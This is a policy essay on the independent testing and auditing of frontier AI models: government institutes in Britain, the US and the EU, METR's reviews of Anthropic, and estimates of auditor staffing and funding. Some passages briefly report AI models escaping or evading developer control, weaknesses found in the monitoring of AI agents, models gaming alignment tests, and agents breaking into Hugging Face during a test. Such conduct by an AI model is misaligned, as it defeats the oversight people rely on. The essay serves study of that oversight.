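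The limits matter more as ministers grow more worried about AI. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. At his request, the institute published a letter that had briefed him on the risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

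Burnham wants governments to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. But in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The announcement contains no measure that would give the institute a right to test a model, and the cyber security bill it mentions applies to essential services, data centres and IT providers.

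### Should the testers become regulators?

The main argument for keeping testers separate from regulators is that companies will be more open with testers who can't punish them. A company may, for example, switch off a model's safeguards for such researchers. If the same people could fine the company or block the launch, its lawyers would probably want to approve every file before sharing it. AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to how companies develop their models, which an adversarial inspector might not get.

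Separating research from enforcement also protects the research. Inspectors who may have to defend a decision in court need fixed procedures, but the institute had to replace its hardest cyber test within months. Specialists who joined to do research might also leave if they had to write enforcement notices.

But dependence on goodwill can also distort the research. A tester who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften the report on the current one. Metcalf and colleagues make a similar point about regulators who deal only with the firms they regulate. The public can't easily tell whether this has happened, because it doesn't see the tests a company refused or the findings the institute kept private. The institute risks being what the Data & Society researchers call a toothless forum.

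*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Its role is already changing. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, and the government has asked it to prepare international standards for discussion. If those standards become binding, the institute's tests will help enforce rules that it wrote itself.

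A testing body can have legal powers without being the regulator. Britain's air accident investigators can demand evidence by law, but the Civil Aviation Authority decides whether an airline may keep flying. Parliament could similarly give the institute a legal right to test any frontier model before release and publish the results, and leave the decision to delay or restrict a model to a regulator. Companies might be less open, but the institute would no longer lose access by publishing unfavourable results. This seems better than voluntary access or a single body that both tests and regulates, provided the regulator has enough specialists to understand the results.

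### The United States: a small center and a sudden ban

The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given CAISI models to test since 2024. In March, NIST (2026) presented the center's focus areas, which include protecting American AI from adversaries and supporting the adoption of AI throughout the economy. Supporting adoption could conflict with the center's testing role if it finds that a model is dangerous.

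It's also much smaller. The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million, while *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Britain spends about six times the higher figure on its institute. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed at a hearing in January that it could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

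On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order did not create a licence, and Just Security, a legal journal, argued that it couldn't have done so without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

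Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to the same effect. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, probably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the department's decision apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. There was no formal test beforehand, and nobody had agreed what would make a model too dangerous to release.

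Anthropic could restore the models on 1 July, after senior officials pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company. OpenAI had agreed under government pressure to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also describes it as licensing in practice. After June, a developer that declines to share a model knows the government can take it off the market overnight. But a licensing law would normally specify which tests the developer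 must pass, how long the decision may take and how to appeal. The public can't check whether the framework does any of this because it is secret.

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for testing | £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | $10 million to $15 million a year for CAISI | About 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Officially voluntary | Lawyers dispute whether the AI Office can demand it |
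| Power to withdraw a model | None for the institute | The Commerce Department used export controls | The Commission can order it |

Opponents of statutory testing, such as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warn that a regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power. The institute prefers companies to share models voluntarily with CAISI a few weeks before release. The June ban gives that fear some support, since Anthropic already had a bad relationship with the administration. But the ban happened without any testing law. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would have made it easier to tell whether officials were worried about safety or punishing a company.

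The United States also differs from Britain on publication. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, so if the reports were accurate, the halt wasn't complete. The voluntary framework doesn't cover open models like Kimi K3, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

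Congress could at least make the center more secure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would establish the center in law and give it slightly more money. A future administration would then find it harder to close the center or direct its work for political reasons, and that stability might help the center recruit. But the center would mostly keep doing what it does now, so the Commerce Department could still ban a model without asking the center to test it.

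## Outside reviewers inside frontier AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers and desks in its offices. They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026) of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. It can still make them remove certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

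Anthropic gives outside reviewers access, although no law required it to. It explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish details that would help criminals or competitors, so it shows those details to outsiders, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

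METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. Its two largest publications on the company in autumn 2026 are the best public evidence of what an invited reviewer can find out and what the company can still withhold.

### Who METR is and who pays for it

METR studies advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership. The blogger SE Gyges puts the total at about 35 employees in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026).

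Donors pay for most of METR's work. They include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models.

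In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to its *Updates* page. If an employee costs $400,000 a year, that sum would pay 35 people for about five years. METR's small size is therefore unlikely to be due to a lack of money.

METR's reviews include narrow, practical tests and comparisons between companies. In March 2026, one METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could escape their developers' control.

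### The October review

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. Because Anthropic is making an argument about its own models, readers need a way to judge whether that argument holds.

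*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it offered METR wider access, and it could veto publication. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

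The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

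That makes the finding of "low" risk much less reassuring than it sounds. Limited capability protects people only until a more capable model replaces this one, while good safeguards might also protect them from next year's model. And if Anthropic's methods would have missed a higher risk, their finding is limited evidence that the risk was low.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who had read only the public report would probably have overestimated it.

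### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), took much more work. It examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 140 person-days. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and went through data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI inside the company.

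*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the access Anthropic gave METR. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and could ask researchers how to interpret them. It also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, which matters because a model can help build its successor months before the public hears of it, if the public ever does. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access was better than METR had expected.

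Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence is a calculation from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score:

acceleration = yearly rise in the score since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before

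In its main analysis, METR found that the score has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, equivalent to going from 10 points a year to 19. The statistical margin runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

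AI's share of the speed-up is harder to estimate. METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. The rest would come from other causes, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Such gains may not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers can still have to wait for computers and their experiments may lead nowhere.

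Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not carry over to messier work. Even so, if METR judged the risk low in its October review mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and the models are now improving about twice as fast, that conclusion will go out of date sooner.

### What the public report left out

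In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

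The difference matters because Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the large assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders could not have made that argument from the public version alone.

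But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

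Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a respectable reason, since most people worried about the speed of AI would not want a public guide to faster AI research. But a company trying to protect its lead would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

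Redactions were less of a problem earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic withheld five passages, and METR thought the public lost little as a result. The November study, however, dealt with how to build better models faster, which is the most commercially valuable question. As more of the danger comes from AI that does research, companies will probably want to hide more of the evidence about it.

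One remedy would be to let a second team, perhaps from Britain's AI Security Institute, see the same evidence and say publicly whether it agrees. Readers still couldn't check the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one small group's judgement, as they do now. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the study led many people to expect rapid self-improvement of AI sooner.

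### Publication without power

METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so whatever it had found, it couldn't have declared the warning threshold crossed, delayed a model or required better monitoring. In the Data & Society researchers' terms, METR is a toothless forum chosen by the actor, Anthropic.

Publishing a review can still have some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR then prepared an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and published both reviews. A company that has invited a reviewer and publicly announced it will find it awkward to ignore the result. Publication is likely to have more effect when the correction is easy, such as revising an argument in a report, than when it would mean holding back a product.

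A regulator could continue the work where METR has to stop. The EU's AI Office could use its powers to demand the evidence behind METR's redactions, at least if the AI Act covers models before release. The office's small safety unit would know from METR's studies what to ask for, which could save a lot of searching.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer also needs employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

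The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

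Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because they don't know what the researchers passed on or what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know.

Outside review suffers whichever side is right. About 15 Anthropic employees spoke to METR for the November study and gave explanations that METR couldn't have got from a spreadsheet. An employee who isn't sure which answer could get them fired will stick to what the company has already approved. Companies could reduce this danger by agreeing with the reviewer in writing, before the work starts, on what staff may discuss and who decides unclear cases. They could also promise not to punish staff for honest mistakes in answering a reviewer's questions.

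On 22 October, despite the dispute, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, looked for weaknesses in the monitoring and found several new ones.

### Proposals to make outside review regular

All this happened because two companies agreed to it. Several proposals would make outside review more regular, but they differ in how much control the company would keep over the reviewer.

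*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels" to help readers tell thorough audits from superficial ones. At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At Level 4, they would continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that work even if the company tries to deceive them. METR's eleven-week study would fall towards the lower end because it had an end date and relied on records and interviews that Anthropic provided. A permanent team comes closer to continuous review, but it would still need a way to detect altered records.

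The levels grade the audit but don't by themselves determine who hires the auditor. Unless a law or regulator requires otherwise, the company would hire the auditor and could choose a different one the following year.

Some American state legislators have taken up a model in which the state would license private "independent verification organisations". A developer would choose and pay one of them, and receive a certificate if it passed. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. The state could withdraw the licence of an organisation that certified everyone, but it would first have to detect the problem. Developers could also look for a lenient organisation, as car owners do with inspectors, and they would have far more money at stake.

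Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company commit to admitting a permanent team of outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require frontier companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. The law would also let the government block risky training, so it could act on the evaluators' findings. A bill would still have to settle who selects the evaluators and who pays them.

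Hungary has proposed that EU safety teams work inside the companies. This would be closest to bank supervision, because the reviewers would answer to a public authority. American developers might well refuse to admit European officials to their San Francisco offices, and the EU would then have to decide whether to threaten the companies' access to its market.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the reviewer | Who pays | Who can end the work |
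|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free tokens | Anthropic |
| Audits graded by assurance level | The company, unless a law says otherwise | Normally the company | The company, unless a law says otherwise |
| State-licensed verification organisations | The developer, from those the state has licensed | The developer | The developer can switch; the state can withdraw the licence |
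| Amodei's November plan | The law would have to settle this | The law would have to settle this | A company could no longer do without evaluators |
| Hungary's EU teams | Presumably an EU body | Presumably the EU, unless it charges the companies | Presumably the EU body |

The most important of these questions is probably who can end the work. Anthropic can choose not to renew METR's invitation if it dislikes a finding, though METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not taking Anthropic's money. By Hartmann's definition, METR looks more like a third party than New York's bias auditors do.

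### Dependence on the company

Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The free tokens METR receives are worth money even if it would never sell them. Gyges also notes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that received money from the foundation Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for the government, so a bank can't ask them to leave.

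The comparison with banks is the weakest part of Amodei's September proposal, and Gyges is right to attack it. METR had tried in earlier years to correct the impression that it was auditing anybody. I worry less about the tokens than about the access, because any evaluator has to run the company's models and someone has to pay for that.

METR responds to concerns about its independence with a conflict-of-interest policy and a promise to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove. Its record is better evidence of its independence, because a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have called the risk report far from adequate, especially in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. But none of the 2026 reviews concluded that Anthropic should stop using or selling a model. Until METR reaches such a conclusion, nobody can know whether it would publish it as readily, or how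 long Anthropic would keep inviting METR to review its work afterwards.

### Too few reviewers and too little science

METR has six people, about a sixth of its staff, at Anthropic. It has run pilot assessments with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Placing six people at each would take 30, nearly all of METR's employees, including administrative staff. The EU's AI Office would have to send three-quarters of its safety unit to do the same. Gyges considers this a fatal objection, because Anthropic alone employs thousands of people.

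The comparison with Anthropic's whole workforce exaggerates the difficulty, since most of its thousands of employees don't produce evidence about catastrophic risk. METR's staff used to think that companies' willingness to share information limited their work more than the size of their team did. That may have changed now that one company has let outside reviewers in and others have pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reviews also take up the time of the company's engineers, who have to explain the systems and prepare the data.

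More people wouldn't solve the scientific problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science supports it. An accountant can check a balance sheet against accounting rules, but AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check in the same way. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good results on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test.

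This is a reason to be especially cautious about certificates. If a state gave a developer protection in court because a licensed organisation had certified its models as safe, that protection would depend on a judgement that researchers don't yet know how to make reliably. METR's reviews avoid this problem by stating how unsure the reviewers are. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

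### Leaks

Every outsider who learns how a company trains its models could pass that information on, through carelessness or by taking a job with a competitor. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Anthropic probably also reduces the risk of leaks by providing its own computers, because less of the data has to leave the company.

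METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen a key giving access to public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A reviewer that works with five competing developers is a more attractive target than one that works with a single developer. Keeping each company's material on that company's machines would limit what a thief could get from METR, but it would also let the company see what its reviewers were reading.

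### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase describes rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can profit from strict rules if smaller competitors can't afford to follow them.

A team of six evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year. That is about 0.01% of revenue for a developer with yearly sales of $20 billion, but 10% for a start-up with sales of $24 million. The company must also pay its own staff to support the evaluators, and a start-up has fewer engineers to spare.

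The usual response to concerns about the burden on small companies is to exempt them, and Amodei's plan applies to frontier developers. A start-up that builds a frontier model on little revenue would still have to comply, because the danger comes from the model, not the company's size. A public fund could pay the start-up's evaluators, which would also keep them independent of the company.

The plan's waiting period also fits poorly with Sacks's charge. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The delay would most hurt whichever company has the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Sacks has a better case if the law lets established developers shape the tests, because evaluators who learned their methods inside Anthropic may come to treat its way of working as the standard for other companies.

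## How many public auditors: an estimate from nine other regimes

The EU's AI safety unit has about 40 people, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and METR has about 35 employees in all. We can judge whether that is enough by counting the people who check other risky products. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) did this using nine audit regimes and concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public auditors for advanced AI. Its estimates range from fewer than 30 to 2,000, depending on which regime AI oversight should resemble.

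Eight of the regimes are American. They cover aircraft, medical devices, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's supervision of large online platforms.

### Three tasks and four kinds of auditor

Stein and colleagues use "audit" broadly to include evaluations, inspections and monitoring. They divide every audit into three tasks: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. If a government wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an expert first has to write the test. Someone then runs the model through it and records the answers, and someone decides whether the result is acceptable.

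Different organisations can take on different tasks. US aviation regulators are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

The study distinguishes four kinds of auditor. The examples in the table come from the AI cases described earlier.

| Auditor | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
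| Public body | Britain's AI Security Institute | Doesn't depend on the company for money, and a law can give it access | Slow to expand |
| Private auditor appointed by a public body | Contractors for the EU's AI Office | Specialist skills, and less reason to please the company | Tendering takes time, and the auditor may also sell services to the company |
| Private auditor chosen by the company | New York City's bias auditors | The market can grow quickly when demand rises | May be lenient to win the next contract |
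| Internal auditor | Anthropic's own risk assessors | Knows the product and has the best access | Shares the company's interests |

METR doesn't fit neatly into any row, because Anthropic chose it but doesn't pay it.

### A rule for dividing the work

Stein and colleagues derive a three-step rule from the nine regimes.

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are poorly understood, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the auditor has to see sensitive information. A critical audit should go to a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
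2. If the audit is less critical, consider efficiency. Private auditors have an advantage when there are many audits to do and few secrets involved.
3. Choose the auditor whose strengths match the answers.

For advanced AI, the rule gives public bodies a direct role in tests that need access to a model's internal workings and in tests for dangerous abilities. Private firms, supervised by a public body, could run standard benchmarks and check a company's management and most of its security.

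New York City's bias audits would pass this test in principle. A private auditor can do the calculation because it is standard and involves no state secrets. But the test also requires a public body to check the auditors, and the city's department missed most of the problems that the State Comptroller found. METR's work at Anthropic is a harder case. The information is sensitive and the science is unsettled, which favors a publicly appointed reviewer, but Anthropic appointed METR itself.

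The rule is sensible, though the evidence behind it is thin. Stein and colleagues rated each industry low, medium or high on up to seven conditions, scored the ratings 1, 2 or 3, and averaged them. They had to use rough substitutes for some conditions, counting Google News results to measure public concern and relying partly on the page count of technical standards to measure uncertainty about risk.

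Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43, medical devices 2.29, power grids 1.86 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, so it could be less critical than power grids or more critical than nuclear cybersecurity. A government can't use the rule to choose which staffing level to copy until somebody narrows that range.

### Working out the staff numbers

The staffing estimate is a simple ratio:

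auditors for AI = (audit staff in the other regime ÷ its industry's revenue) × AI industry's revenue

For aviation, Stein and colleagues started with the 5,140 people in the Federal Aviation Administration's flight standards service. They assumed that a third worked on certification and inspection, then removed a fifth of those to exclude enforcement, which left 1,370. They added 452 of the 1,354 people in aircraft certification, for a total of 1,822. The industry's American revenue was about $63 billion, so there were 28.9 auditors for every $1 billion of revenue. Applying that ratio to the American market for generative AI, which was worth $25 billion in 2024, gives 723 auditors. They reported this as a range of 600 to 900.

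| Regime | Audit staff | US revenue, $ billion | Staff per $1 billion | Staff for a $25 billion industry | Range in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 0.36 | 100 | 2,500 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 63 | 28.9 | 723 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 0.81 | 13.6 | 340 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 184.6 | 6.5 | 163 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 160.8 | 0.2 | 5 | Under 30 |
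| Accounting | 2 | 145 | 0.01 | Under 1 | Under 30 |

The study's nuclear figures are inconsistent. Dividing 36 by 0.36 gives 100 people per $1 billion, but the study prints 66.67. The printed ratio would give 1,667 auditors, which fits the study's published range.

The nuclear row has bigger problems. Only 12 of the 36 posts support the cybersecurity programme. The others cover plant workers' fitness for duty and mock attacks on the plants. The revenue figures for aircraft and medical devices are sales of the products that the government checks, but the nuclear figure is a rough estimate of the market for plant cybersecurity, which is tiny compared with the plants' electricity sales. If the plants sold $36 billion worth of electricity a year, the ratio would be one auditor per $1 billion, and the AI industry would need 25 auditors instead of 2,000.

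The staff count in the accounting row, by contrast, is too low. It includes two posts at the Securities and Exchange Commission that deal with the board overseeing the audit firms, but leaves out the board's own inspectors. Aviation and medical devices are the better comparisons because their staff and revenue figures both relate to the product being inspected, though their staff numbers still depend on assumptions about how offices divide their time.

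Auditors' expertise matters as well as their number. In aviation and medical devices, 70% to 90% of auditors are technical specialists, compared with at most 20% in credit ratings. A government that hired 700 people to read company paperwork would match aviation's headcount but could not examine the product as aviation's auditors can.

### What today's revenue would imply

The AI industry is much larger than it was in 2024. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic had about $17 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. At that rate, the two companies together would take in about $108 billion a year.

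| Pattern | Auditors per $1 billion | For $25 billion | For $108 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 50–80 | 1,250–2,000 | 5,400–8,640 |
| Aviation | 24–36 | 600–900 | 2,592–3,888 |
| Medical devices | 4–8 | 100–200 | 432–864 |

The $108 billion figure is rough. Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). The total also includes sales outside the United States and leaves out Google, Meta and every other developer.

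The last column wouldn't be a good staffing plan even if the total were more exact. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 1,127% in a year, according to the CNBC report that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Anthropic S-1*. Under the formula, the number of people auditing Anthropic should also have grown about twelvefold. But Anthropic is still one company with one set of safety policies, and the number of tests a model needs doesn't rise in proportion to its paying customers.

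Revenue can also fail to reflect danger. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, which brings in no revenue. A developer that gives away a powerful model may have little revenue, even though anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

More sales create some extra work, because they usually mean more users, more kinds of use and more incidents to investigate. But that work is unlikely to grow in proportion to revenue.

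Stein and colleagues admit that revenue is an imperfect measure, and call their calculation "only a first, simplistic estimate". They also didn't measure whether any of the nine regimes works. If aviation has too few inspectors, or more than it needs, the formula carries that mistake over to AI.

### Counting the work instead

The study has a second estimate that doesn't depend on revenue. Eleven people from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits estimated how much work an audit of one model would take within one to three years, if the risks were high. Four of the tasks were much larger than the rest: attacks on the model by outside experts, tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. The eleven thought each would take 10 to 100 people for a month. Judging the results would take another 3 to 20 people.

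Those five tasks would take one person between 43 and 420 months, or roughly 3.6 to 35 years. If ten developers each released four major models a year, auditing all of them would take between 143 and 1,400 people. The true range is probably a little narrower, since the experts are unlikely to have estimated too low on every task, or too high on every task.

This method is better because its estimate rises with the number of models, not with prices. But the upper figure is still ten times the lower one. The estimate covers all auditors, whoever employs them, so the government would need fewer of its own if private firms ran the user studies and the standard tests. The lower figure is not far above the number of technical staff Britain's institute already has, although the institute also does research.

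### Who should pay

At $400,000 each, 900 auditors would cost $360 million a year, or a third of one percent of the industry's $108 billion in sales. OpenAI's share of this cost, in proportion to revenue, would be about $33 million a quarter. That would make little difference to its operating loss, which 凤凰网 also reported was $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

A government can pay for oversight from general taxation, as Britain does, or charge fees to the companies it supervises. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies mostly on fees. By law, it must recover about 100% of its budget this way, apart from certain excluded activities, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It requested $971.5 million for that year, of which just over $152 million was for excluded activities, Nuclear News reported in *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026).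 It therefore had to collect about $819.4 million, or 84% of the total, from the industry.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more even mix of tax money and fees. For 2026 it asked for $3.2 billion in tax money and $3.6 billion in fees. In the law that Congress passed, fees covered nearly 51% of the total, a historic high according to the National Law Review. The share varies widely within the agency. Fees provide $13.4 million of the $1,184.7 million for its food programme, about 1%, according to the FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Operating Plan for FY 2026*. For human drugs, a 2014 budget proposal had companies paying close to two-thirds, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA's Budget Proposal*.

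Fees make the companies that create the risk pay for oversight, and the regulator doesn't have to compete with hospitals and schools for all its money. But its budget can still depend on politics. For example, Congress decides each year how much the FDA may collect in fees and how much tax money it gets, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* explains.

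A regulator might go easy on the companies that fund it, but the risk is smaller than when a company hires its own auditor, because a drug maker can't take its fee to a more lenient FDA. In the trial that Raji and colleagues cite, auditors also became more accurate when a common fund paid them. Companies still have some influence because Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and each renewal lets them press for faster reviews. According to the FDA, the current programme runs to 2027 and includes performance goals for the agency. For AI, a government could reduce this influence by making the fee permanent and keeping deadlines out of the fee law.

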